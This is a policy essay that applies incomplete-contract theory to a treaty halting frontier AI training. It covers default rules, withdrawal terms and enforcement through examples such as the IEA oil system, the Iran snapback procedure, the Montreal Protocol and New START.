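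### Could clever procedures replace the missing terms?

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, question whether missing terms should cause hold-up. They argue that parties don't need to describe future events if they can foresee how much they might gain or lose from them. The contract can specify the gains each party should receive, and the parties can fill in the physical details once they know them.

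In one example from the literature on incomplete contracts, a buyer will need a good worth *v*, but nobody yet knows which good it will be. The contract lets the seller name a good later, and the buyer either pays *v* for it or rejects it and pays nothing. The seller therefore has an incentive to name the right good. Similarly, B could propose a threshold during the crisis, and A could either accept it for a fixed payment or reject it and pay nothing. B would want to propose a limit that A found worth the payment, even though neither state could have specified that limit when signing the treaty.

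A payment that depends on something outsiders cannot see, such as what a halt costs B, needs a more elaborate procedure. Hart describes one for a coal mine and a power plant, and it would work like this for two states:

1. B announces what the halt would cost it, say 60. If A accepts the figure, it determines the payment and the procedure ends.
2. If A thinks the true cost is 40, it can challenge. B must then pay a fine of 500 to a third party.
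3. B chooses whether to halt for a payment of 50, halfway between the two figures.
4. If B agrees, it has shown that its cost is below 60, and A receives the 500. If B refuses, A pays the third party a fine of 500 as well.

If B's true cost is 60, it would lose 10 by agreeing, so it refuses and A pays a fine for a false accusation. If the cost is 40, B gains 10 by agreeing. A therefore challenges B only when B lies. B expects this, so it tells the truth and nobody pays a fine.

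Maskin and Tirole prove that procedures of this general kind can achieve whatever a fully detailed contract could, under conditions that most models of incomplete contracts satisfy. Unless the parties dislike risk, they must also be able to commit not to renegotiate. Maskin and Tirole are pointing out a tension in models of hold-up, which assume that people can calculate all their future gains and losses but cannot use that ability when they write the contract. Maskin and Tirole do not claim that anybody should use such procedures in practice.

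The mechanism's weak point is renegotiation. When A's challenge is about to fail, the two states would have to pay a large fine to a third party, so both would prefer to write a new contract and share the money. If B expects a share, it may refuse the offer of 50 even though it lied.

Hart and Moore's *Foundations of incomplete contracts* (1998) and a 1999 paper by Ilya Segal used this weakness to strengthen the theory of hold-up. In Segal's model, only one of many possible goods is the right one to trade. As the number of possible goods grows, the best contract does little better than no contract. According to Hart, such results require that both parties are indifferent to risk, cannot use third parties, and can always renegotiate.

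If the parties dislike risk even slightly, Maskin and Tirole get round the problem by having the side that loses a challenge pay its fine to the other side as a lottery. A suitable lottery is very unpleasant for the payer and worth nothing on balance to the recipient, who then has no reason to sabotage a valid challenge. *Buyer-Option Contracts Restored* raises a different objection to the models, about how they treat a buyer who proposes an inefficient trade to improve its bargaining position. It finds that, with a different treatment, the parties need only a simple contract in which the buyer selects the good and decides whether to accept delivery.

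Hart is somewhat uneasy with his own side's assumptions. He says he knows of no real contract that uses a Maskin–Tirole procedure, and of few that assign bargaining power directly. He concludes that people are not fully rational.

The assumptions about renegotiation and third parties are easier to accept for states than for companies, because two governments can always reopen talks and nobody could collect a ruinous fine from either. Governments facing a possible catastrophe are unlikely to be indifferent to risk, but the lottery that exploits dislike of risk may need very large penalties, which nobody could collect from them. Hold-up therefore seems likely to remain a problem in a halt treaty even if Maskin and Tirole are right about ideal contracts.

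Laboratory experiments have tested a procedure devised by John Moore and Rafael Repullo, on whose work Maskin and Tirole built. In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2018) found that the procedure failed to make people tell the truth in a substantial number of cases, even when both sides knew exactly what the good was worth. In *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) found that large fines provoked retaliation against people who had used arbitration legitimately.

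In the example of the two states, B could retaliate against a challenge by refusing A's offer, and would lose only 10 by doing so. If B has lied and its cost is 40, it has already paid the fine of 500 by the time it receives the offer of 50. Accepting would earn B 10 and let A collect the fine, while refusing would forgo that 10 and make A pay 500 as well. If A expects B to retaliate, it won't challenge, and B can lie safely.

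Fehr and colleagues were able to design a procedure that led to high rates of truth-telling once they accounted for people's wish to return kindness and unkindness. Drafters of a halt treaty would have to account for this wish too, perhaps by keeping penalties modest. For example, a state that raised a false alarm could lose the right to raise alarms for six months, which would discourage careless accusations while giving states little reason to retaliate.

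### Emergency oil measures that go ahead unless a vote stops them

Some treaties already contain simpler defaults. Sixteen countries signed the Agreement on an International Energy Program in November 1974, a year after Arab producers cut off oil to the United States and some of its allies. It created an emergency oil-sharing system run by the International Energy Agency (IEA). If the group loses at least 7% of its supply, members must share the available oil and cut consumption by 7%, or by 10% if the loss reaches 12%.

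Article 19 makes these measures the default. The IEA's secretariat first finds that a shortage has occurred or is likely. A committee then has 48 hours to meet and another 48 to report, and the Governing Board has 48 hours after that to meet. The measures go ahead unless the board votes within a further 48 hours to stop or change them. Stopping them takes a special majority, larger than the one for ordinary decisions. The process takes about eight days, and members then have 15 days to act.

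A reluctant government would therefore have to persuade most of the others, and could not demand much in return for its consent. A halt treaty could copy the rule almost exactly, replacing the secretariat's finding with an inspectorate's. Eight days might still be too slow if a training run was nearly finished.

IEA members have never used this procedure. Most oil crises have been too small to reach the 7% trigger, and governments have preferred to release oil from their emergency stocks by joint decision. In January 1991 they approved a plan for releasing stocks and activated it six days later, when the air war against Iraq began. In March 2026, after the war with Iran disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, they unanimously agreed to release 400 million barrels, their largest release up to then.

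This record shows that consensus can work quickly among governments that want the same thing. It is weaker evidence that consensus would work quickly in a halt, because the United States and China might disagree about whether to stop at all. Nobody knows whether Article 19 would have worked if an important member had refused to share its oil.

### The disputed return of sanctions on Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used a default rule to prevent a veto in the UN Security Council from blocking the return of sanctions. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Under Resolution 2231, any state that took part in the deal could notify the council of what it believed was significant non-performance. The council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution that kept the relief in place. If it didn't, the old sanctions returned, an arrangement known as snapback.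 Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. They offered to delay the sanctions if Iran let inspectors return, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 9 September Iran agreed with the International Atomic Energy Agency on a way to resume inspections, but the Europeans did not think this was enough. A resolution to keep the relief received four of the council's 15 votes on 19 September. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension also received four. The sanctions returned at the end of the 30 days.

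Because of the default, Iran and its supporters needed European consent to prevent the return of UN sanctions. Otherwise, the Europeans would have needed Russian and Chinese consent to restore them. But the default produced no settlement, and Iran, Russia and China denied that the sanctions had legally returned. They argued that the Europeans had not properly followed the deal's dispute procedure and had failed to keep their own promises.

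The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 but tried in 2020 to use snapback, the procedure for restoring UN sanctions, arguing that Resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant. Most of the Security Council rejected the attempt. A halt treaty should therefore state exactly who can trigger a default rule, whether a state loses that right when it leaves or stops complying, and whether the parties must try anything else first.

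Snapback was also due to expire on 18 October 2025, which put pressure on the Europeans as well as on Iran. If the Europeans had waited much longer, they would have lost their main source of influence. A default that expires during a crisis could similarly push a government to invoke it before having good evidence.

### Tightening the ozone limits without new ratifications

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They expected to learn more about the damage later, so Article 2 lets them adjust the limits without each country ratifying the change. The parties first seek consensus. If that fails, they can adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds majority of those voting. Under a change agreed in 1990, this must include majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. An adjustment binds every party, including those that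 voted against it, six months after official notice.

The original protocol required a 50% cut in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known of these chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 developed countries moved their deadline up to 1996. The parties have adopted their adjustments by consensus. The possibility of a vote may have helped, since a government that knew it could be outvoted had less to gain from holding out, but this is hard to prove.

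Under the Montreal Protocol, the old limit stands by default until the parties adopt a new one. This was tolerable because the limits already required cuts and the ozone layer changed over years. A training threshold can lose most of its usefulness in the same time. The Protocol's six-month wait before a new limit takes effect would also be far too long in a crisis.

Adjustments apply only to chemicals that the protocol already covers. Adding hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) in 2016 required an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The same division would make sense in a halt treaty. The parties could lower a FLOP threshold by adjustment but would need a slower procedure to replace FLOP with a different measure of danger. If that replacement became urgent, however, any state whose ratification mattered could hold out.

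An adjustment also cannot bind a country that has not joined. China and India stayed out at first and wanted financial help to adopt safer chemicals. In 1990 the parties created a fund of $160 million for its first three years, to rise to $240 million if both countries joined, and both did. The money paid for substitutes that poorer countries needed, so it was better spent than most payments to a reluctant state.

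### The seabed deadline that produced no rules

A deadline can also favour the state that wants to go ahead. The International Seabed Authority controls mining on ocean floor that belongs to no country, but its members have struggled to agree on rules for commercial mining. Under a 1994 agreement, a state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract can require the authority's council to finish the rules within two years. If the council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the plan based on existing principles.

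Nauru, a Pacific island state, invoked this rule in June 2021 on behalf of a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. The deadline passed in July 2023 without an agreement, and members also missed their next target of finishing the rules in 2025.

The deadline made the council meet more often and treat the subject as urgent, but states disagreed about what the default required. Some thought the council had to approve an application, while others thought it could consider one and refuse. In 2023 council members declared that commercial mining should not take place without rules. In April 2025 The Metals Company applied for permission under American law instead, since the United States has never joined the underlying treaty.

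A vague default rule is another term left to settle, so a rule that restricts training "provisionally" should specify the FLOP threshold above which it applies and how long it lasts. A company that dislikes the default may also look for a country outside the treaty with enough chips for AI training.

### Which default suits a halt

Drafters could choose any of three defaults for cases where the treaty has been activated but the parties cannot agree on a threshold.

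| Default | Who has to ask for a change | Who gains from stalling | What goes wrong during the talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training continues | States that fear the danger | States whose laboratories are catching up or close to finishing a run | Somebody may complete a dangerous model |
| The last threshold stands | Usually states that think it has become too loose | States whose laboratories can do more below it as methods improve | The limit gets weaker every month |
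| A strict interim threshold applies | States that want to resume training | States that want their rivals to stay stopped | Harmless training stops too |

If the default is that training continues, A is in its original position and gets nothing unless B consents. This default is the easiest for states to sign because it commits them to nothing in advance. It also lets a pivotal state demand the most in return for its consent.

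Keeping the last threshold is better, but it loses value as it ages. Suppose it gives A 80% of the halt's full value when it is new and 50% two years later. In the model, A's payment to B would then rise from 18 to 37.5 if A had foreseen the decline and invested accordingly. B would also gain by prolonging the talks. Lowering the threshold automatically each year would keep the default roughly as strong.

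A strict interim threshold protects A best during the talks, but it may stop a lot of useful work for nothing. Suppose each day of unrestricted training does the parties 10 units of harm if the danger is real, and each day under the strict limit does them 1 unit of harm if it isn't. The strict default is then better if the chance of real danger is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. If the possible harm were ten times as large, a chance of about 1% would be enough. People who think AI catastrophes are very unlikely could reasonably prefer the last threshold, and this example doesn't show whether they are right.

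The strict default also gives new leverage to the state that prefers to keep the limit. Suppose the alarm turns out to be exaggerated, and relaxing the limit would be worth 60 to B and cost A 10. If they split the combined gain of 50 equally, B has to pay A 35 for permission to resume, which covers A's loss of 10 and gives it 25 of the gain. A would therefore have a reason to exaggerate the remaining danger. A state whose laboratories were behind might refuse almost any payment to relax the limit, because it would rather keep the leaders stopped.

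This leverage could discourage research that would make it safe to end the halt. Suppose B can spend *y* on methods for training models safely, and the results will be worth 20√*y* to B once it is allowed to use them. If B needs A's consent and has to share that value equally, it will spend 25 instead of 100. This is the original model with the roles reversed, so the strict default that protects A's spending on inspectors reduces B's spending on safety.

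Drafters can limit the problem by making it easier to leave the strict threshold than to change the permanent one. A technical body could release any training run that passed a test the parties had chosen in advance, so B would need to satisfy the test rather than A. This works only as well as the test detects danger. The parties would still have to decide together on runs that no good test covers.

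An expiry date would also limit the leverage, but a sudden expiry would give B a reason to wait for it, as under MIRI's 30-day rule. Raising the threshold gradually would weaken that incentive, because neither side's bargaining position would suddenly improve on a single date. For example, an interim threshold of 10²³ FLOP that doubled every 60 days would return to 10²⁴ in about 200 days. The parties could adopt a permanent threshold at any point, and the technical body could pause the increases if it found new evidence of danger.

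A strict default would probably be the hardest of the three to negotiate, because governments with leading laboratories would see it as a way for rivals to stop them. They might accept it more readily if it applied only after activation, required a written finding that met conditions in the treaty, and started from a threshold well above what universities and small companies use. If they still refused, a threshold that fell automatically each year would be a reasonable second choice, since the reductions would not depend on anyone's finding.

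## Whether the agreed rights hold without a court

Economists developed the theory of incomplete contracts for firms, which can go to court. If a car company owns a plant and the manager refuses to make a redesigned part, the company can dismiss the manager and, if necessary, get a court order to take back the plant. A state that dislikes a decision under a halt treaty can refuse to carry it out or leave the treaty, and its data centres stay on its own territory. Every party therefore keeps withdrawal as a residual decision right, no matter whom the treaty names to settle its open terms.

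The lack of a court to enforce the agreed rights is the main objection to applying the theory to treaties, but it still matters who the treaty names to decide. A government that defies a decision it had agreed to accept has broken a promise, and others can more easily justify punishing it than if the treaty had left the matter open. The agreed rights hold as long as a government would lose more than it gains by defying a decision or leaving the treaty.

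### What a state must do to leave

The MIRI draft lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, a standard phrase in arms control. The party must give 12 months' notice and use that time to help the others make sure it cannot build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must disable its chipmaking equipment and every chip cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, or send them abroad to a place the Executive Council approves. After leaving, it could still face "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres.

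Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond those they found in earlier treaties. In effect, a state could leave the treaty but would still be bound by the halt. If the United States withdrew, it would have to give up most of the world's AI chips, and nobody could force it to. It would also apparently keep its council seat during the notice period, so it could veto every proposed destination for the chips.

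Finke recommends requiring four months' notice to withdraw, based on how quickly a rival could build a data centre. In Finke's scenario, a country outside the treaty acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre to house them. Members need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, while the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale site allows 12 months. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

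Four months is shorter than the notice period in roughly seven in ten of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau examined in 2010. But a longer period might not restrain a frightened government. If it believed an outsider was six months from a decisive lead, it would probably not wait a year to resume training.

If the drafters say nothing about leaving, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supplies the rules. Article 54 lets a party leave as the treaty provides or with the consent of all the other parties. For treaties without an exit clause, Article 56 allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then requires 12 months' notice. The United States has never ratified the convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

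Article 62 also lets a party withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms their remaining obligations. Finke thinks the most likely case would be an outsider gaining a realistic chance to overtake the members. However, drafters who discussed that possibility would weaken any later claim that nobody foresaw it. If they want it to be a ground for withdrawal, they should include it in the exit clause.

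| Treaty or rule | Notice | Accepted reason for leaving | Physical steps before leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 12 months | Extraordinary events | Remove or disable larger chip clusters and chipmaking equipment |
| Finke's proposal | 4 months | Extraordinary events | None specified |
| New START, a US–Russian nuclear treaty | 3 months | Extraordinary events | None |
| Treaty with no exit clause | 12 months, if there is any right to leave | The parties' intention or the nature of the treaty | None |

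The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has a stricter rule, under which a state at war that has given notice of withdrawal remains bound until the conflict ends. A halt treaty could similarly delay every withdrawal until the halt was over, so that no party could lawfully threaten to leave during a crisis. No state with nuclear weapons has joined the prohibition treaty, so nobody knows whether such a clause would restrain a great power.

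### How a threat to leave reopens settled terms

In the two-state model, settling a term at signature protected A's preparations. A paid B 50 in advance for its consent, invested 100 and got a halt worth 200. If B could leave after A had invested, B would gain 30 from resuming training and lose 10 through sanctions and reduced goodwill, for a net gain of 20. A would lose 200. B's staying is therefore worth 180 to the two states together. If they split that equally, A has to pay B another 110, which is the 20 B gives up by staying plus half of the 180. A would then have spent 260 on a halt worth 200. If A expects this, it will not invest.

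If leaving cost B more than 30, B's threat to leave would not be credible and A would pay nothing extra. A could raise the cost that far by withholding the original 50 until the halt ended, because leaving would then cost B 60. But B would then have to trust A to pay.

A notice period can be valuable to the state that gives notice, as North Korea showed in 1993. It announced it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then reversed the decision before the withdrawal took effect. The next year the United States agreed to arrange fuel oil and two power reactors in return for a freeze on North Korea's plutonium programme. North Korea announced its withdrawal again in 2003, and many treaty members still do not recognise that withdrawal.

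Russia's suspension of New START in 2023 shows that a state can also reopen a bargain without formally leaving. The 2010 treaty limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. The two governments agreed to stop inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023) reports that when Washington asked to resume them in August 2022, Moscow exempted all its sites under a clause that, in the American view, covered only specific problems at particular sites.

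On 21 February 2023 President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START but not withdrawing. Bugos (2023), in *Russia Suspends New START*, reports that he wanted the United States to end its support for Ukraine and bring France and Britain into arms control talks. The Foreign Ministry said the decision could be reversed if Washington showed political will (Interfax, *Decision to suspend New START could be reversible*). A week later Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov again linked American policy on Ukraine to Russia's return to the treaty (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). The Polish institute PISM concluded in *Russia Suspends the New START Treaty* (2023) that Moscow was threatening an arms race to force concessions over Ukraine.

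If so, the attempt failed. The Biden administration met neither condition and responded by withholding its own data and notifications. The U.S. State Department (2025) reported that Russia was still violating the treaty in 2024, and the treaty expired in February 2026. A threat to leave does not always win concessions, but this one still deprived the United States of its inspections.

The two governments never agreed whether the suspension was lawful. The Russian Foreign Ministry, using the language of Article 62, cited a fundamental change of circumstances and accused Washington of a material breach. The State Department called the suspension legally invalid, and the Arms Control Association's *Putin’s Reckless Decision to "Suspend" New START* argued that the treaty did not allow it. No court settled the question, just as none settled the dispute over the return of UN sanctions on Iran.

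Suspension suited Russia better than withdrawal. It took effect within a week instead of three months, and Russia kept the option of returning, as Chatham House's *Nuclear stability for all put at risk by Putin's speech* (2023) noted. Russia also promised to respect the weapons limits, which it could do alone, but refused the access that the other side needed.

A government that wanted to pressure the others during an AI halt would probably also start by refusing inspections. The United States could tolerate Russia's refusal under New START for a time because it judged in January 2023 that Russia had probably stayed within the warhead limit and that the violations did not threaten American security. But during an AI halt, a laboratory could finish a dangerous training run within weeks of the inspectors leaving.

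The MIRI draft's exit terms would make suspension even more tempting, because a state would have to give up its chips if it withdrew but not if it merely suspended the treaty. Drafters could reduce this temptation by providing that a state that refuses to admit inspectors for, say, 14 days has given notice of withdrawal. That state would then face the same penalties as one that formally withdrew, although the other parties would still have to impose them.

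### When keeping the agreement pays

An agreement can hold without a court if each party expects to lose more than it gains by breaking it. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, model such promises in business. A buyer promises a supplier a bonus for good work that both can recognise but neither can prove to a judge. After the supplier has done the work, the buyer could withhold the bonus. The buyer pays because the supplier would otherwise never trust it again, and they could then do only one-off deals.

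The same reasoning gives a condition for a state to comply with a treaty. Let *G* be the one-time gain from a breach and *V* the yearly value of cooperation, compared with what the state would have without the treaty. Let δ be the value today of receiving 1 next year. A state that breaks the agreement gains *G* now and loses *V* in every later year, so it complies if

*G* ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × *V*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a secret training run is worth 100 to a state and cooperation is worth 10 a year. If δ is 0.95, the multiplier is 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19, so the state would lose 19 × 10 = 190 by breaching. It complies because this loss exceeds the 100 it would gain.

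If somebody gained a decisive lead in AI, they would no longer need anyone's cooperation, so the relationship would end. If the chance of this is 10% each year, the state should use 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 in place of δ. The multiplier then falls to about 5.9, the state loses only 59 by breaching, and it cheats.

| Yearly chance that a decisive lead ends the relationship | Cost of a breach | Does a gain of 100 tempt the state to cheat? |
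|---|---|---|
| 0% | 190 | No |
| 2% | 135 | No |
| 5% | 93 | Yes |
| 10% | 59 | Yes |
| 20% | 32 | Yes |

The state starts to cheat once the yearly chance rises above about 4.3%. That chance depends partly on what states expect of one another. If they trust the halt, few will race and the chance may stay near 2%, which leaves compliance the better choice. If they expect cheating, they will race in secret, and the chance may rise to 10%, well past the point where the state starts to cheat. Early signs of good faith, such as registering chips promptly, could therefore affect which outcome occurs.

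A state also has less to lose from a breach if it would do well without the treaty. Baker and colleagues show that a mediocre alternative can make a better agreement impossible, because falling back on it is too mild a punishment. If cooperation were worth only 5 a year more than the alternative, a breach would lose the state 95 even with no chance of a decisive lead, and the state would cheat. An extra payment of 0.3 a year would be enough to make it comply. The same money paid at signature would make no difference, because the state would keep it whether or not it cheated.

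Baker and colleagues' main result is that ownership of an asset changes each side's temptation to break a promise, even when no court can enforce the promise. This partly answers the objection about courts. Control over chips and registers could have the same effect in a halt, which is another reason to give a neutral custodian a copy of the chip register. But the model assumes that ownership is secure, which in business depends on courts. A treaty would need physical arrangements instead, such as keeping the copy in another country.

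### Why a longer future also makes bargaining harder

A state has more to lose by cheating if it expects to deal with the others for a long time. If the relationship in the example were certain to end after five more years, a state would lose at most 43 by breaching, and nothing by breaching in the last year. Treaties with an end date have this weakness. Finke's proposal is one of them, so its parties would need to agree on an extension well before the five-year deadline.

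A long future makes an agreement easier to enforce but also harder to reach. In the first phase of Fearon's model, the contest of endurance described earlier, states hold out longer for terms they expect to live with for decades. In the second, they play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each gains in the short run by cheating although both do better if neither cheats. Earlier scholars tended to treat bargaining and cheating as separate problems that arose on different issues. Fearon argues that nearly every attempt at international cooperation involves both, and that this may help explain the arms competition of the early Cold War.

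A reasonable compromise for a halt treaty would be to make the thresholds temporary but give the treaty and its inspectorate no end date, so that a government that cheated would always have future cooperation to lose. Governments would still fight somewhat over the first threshold, because they would expect it to influence later ones.

### The argument that nobody gets a second chance

Some sceptics think that this whole approach fails because a pause is really a one-shot game. Their argument runs as follows:

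1. Repeated dealings deter cheating only if the victim can retaliate later. A state whose AI could improve faster than its rivals could follow would win permanently, so retaliation would come too late.
2. Everyone notices a nuclear attack, but a state could reach this point in secret. Much of the research would look like ordinary or even safety-related work until then.
3. No government can be sure that its rivals are complying. It should therefore choose the action it would regret least in the worst case, and falling permanently behind would be worse than having raced unnecessarily.

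The first step is too strong if it means that any yearly chance of a final winner makes cooperation impossible. In the example, a 2% chance each year makes the relationship certain to end eventually, yet complying is still the better choice. The relationship can also end at a random date in Baker and colleagues' model. Sceptics can reply that a decisive lead would not arrive at random, because a state would choose to pursue it. In that case, the value of the lead should be counted in *G*. If a secret run were certain to bring a lead worth 1,000, a loss of 190 would not deter anyone.

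However, a secret run might fail, and the state could lose control of its own model. Suppose the run has a 20% chance of bringing a lead worth 1,000 and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in which the state loses 1,500. The expected gain is 200 − 150 = 50, so the state would comply even if it stood to lose only 59 from a breach. If the government puts the chance of catastrophe at 2%, the expected gain is 170, and the state would cheat unless it stood to lose more than that from a breach. Compliance therefore depends heavily on whether governments believe their own laboratories could control such a model.

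The possibility of catastrophe also undermines the argument from regret. A government that raced and lost control of its model would regret that at least as much as falling behind. Racing minimises the worst regret only if one ignores this outcome or thinks it much less serious than a rival's victory.

The second step, about secrecy, is harder to assess. Scher and colleagues think a determined intelligence service would probably notice a large project with many researchers and AI chips, but might miss a few researchers using ordinary hardware. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier work. Inspectors could interview a large share of such a small group if governments allowed it.

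Better detection can deter a breach only if the loss from being caught exceeds the gain. If the gain is 100 and the loss is 190, inspectors need to discover the breach about 53% of the time to deter it. If the loss is only 59, even certain discovery is not enough, and the other states need to stop the training run before it finishes so that the violator doesn't get the gain.

One way to do that is to let governments disable each other's chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install mutual killswitches that let each permanently shut down the other's large clusters. Alternatively, new chips could have hardware locks that stop them working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. If these measures stopped half of all secret runs, the expected gain would fall from 100 to 50, and a loss of 59 would be enough to deter a secret run.

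The MIRI draft does not require locks on new chips or a killswitch, and Finke assumes that neither exists. Locks on new chips would not affect the millions already in use. A killswitch would give its owner a new means of hold-up, because a government could threaten during a trade dispute to shut down the AI systems used by a rival's hospitals and banks.

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a different safeguard. States would agree to use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that generally obey their users but refuse any action that would breach a specified treaty. If AI agents did most of the work of training new models, a government would struggle to start a forbidden run without them. The proposal builds on companies' existing practice of training models to follow written principles, but it still faces unsolved technical, legal and political problems.

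The technical problem is especially awkward for a halt. Scher and colleagues want a halt partly because developers cannot yet make AI systems behave reliably, and users can still bypass models' safeguards. If developers could build agents that always obeyed a treaty, they would have solved part of the problem that made the halt necessary. Rivals would also need proof that a government was not running a less compliant agent somewhere else.

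| Reply to the sceptics | What exists | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Satellites, intelligence services, power and sales records | An international inspectorate with access to data centres, and chips that securely report how people use them |
| Disabling chips | Export controls on new chips | Mutual killswitches and licences that several governments must renew |
| Treaty-following agents | Training models to follow written principles | Agents that reliably refuse to breach a treaty, and a way for rivals to check them |

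The sceptics are therefore right that a halt could not rely on the promise of future cooperation alone. With today's tools, other states could probably detect a large breach but would have no quick, peaceful way to stop it.

### Whether a crisis would bring states together

The hold-up model suggests that a crisis is the worst time to need another state's consent. By contrast, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, think a crisis could make binding global rules for AI possible. They consider such rules close to impossible under present conditions, but a crisis could speed up decisions, weaken vetoes and make inaction too damaging. The opportunity would be brief, because attention moves on and established interests regain their influence.

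They compare three earlier crises. The 2007–08 financial crisis led to stronger international banking rules, which they attribute to four conditions: it hurt all the major powers, suitable institutions already existed, the problem was clear, and a few officials had the authority to act. The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It led to reforms in Britain but few international ones, because no international body had the authority or a plan. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments disputed the origin of the disease, distrusted experts and competed for vaccines, and little lasting cooperation followed.

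This is compatible with the hold-up model, in which B cannot charge A for a halt if both value it equally and lose equally from delay. A crisis that frightened everyone equally would therefore weaken a pivotal state's veto, as Wilkinson and colleagues expect, but one that frightened only A would strengthen it.

An AI crisis might easily resemble the pandemic more than the financial crisis, because the laboratory involved would hold most of the evidence, its government might want to keep that evidence secret, and a rival might suspect a trick to slow it down. Three cases are also a small sample, and the financial one is only partly comparable. Governments agreed the main banking reforms in 2010, well after the worst of the panic, whereas a halt might have to begin within weeks.

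Wilkinson and colleagues recommend preparing treaties that governments can adopt quickly when a crisis comes. They say states should agree in advance on a draft's scope, main obligations and approach to enforcement, and put the rest in modules they can adapt to the crisis. They cite as a precedent the 2016 agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons. An American-led draft of that agreement was ready years before governments were willing to adopt it. This supports fixing a halt treaty's basic duties early and leaving some details open. But an unsigned draft cannot give inspectors a right of entry, and governments are unlikely to spend much on preparing to enforce it.

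Even if a crisis persuaded governments to halt training, their fear might fade before the danger did. In the compliance example, a state that came to value cooperation at 5 a year instead of 10 would start to cheat. Governments should therefore use the first weeks of the halt for steps that are hard to reverse, such as moving chips into monitored data centres and giving copies of the registers to a custodian abroad. A state that later lost interest in the halt would find it harder to resume training in secret.
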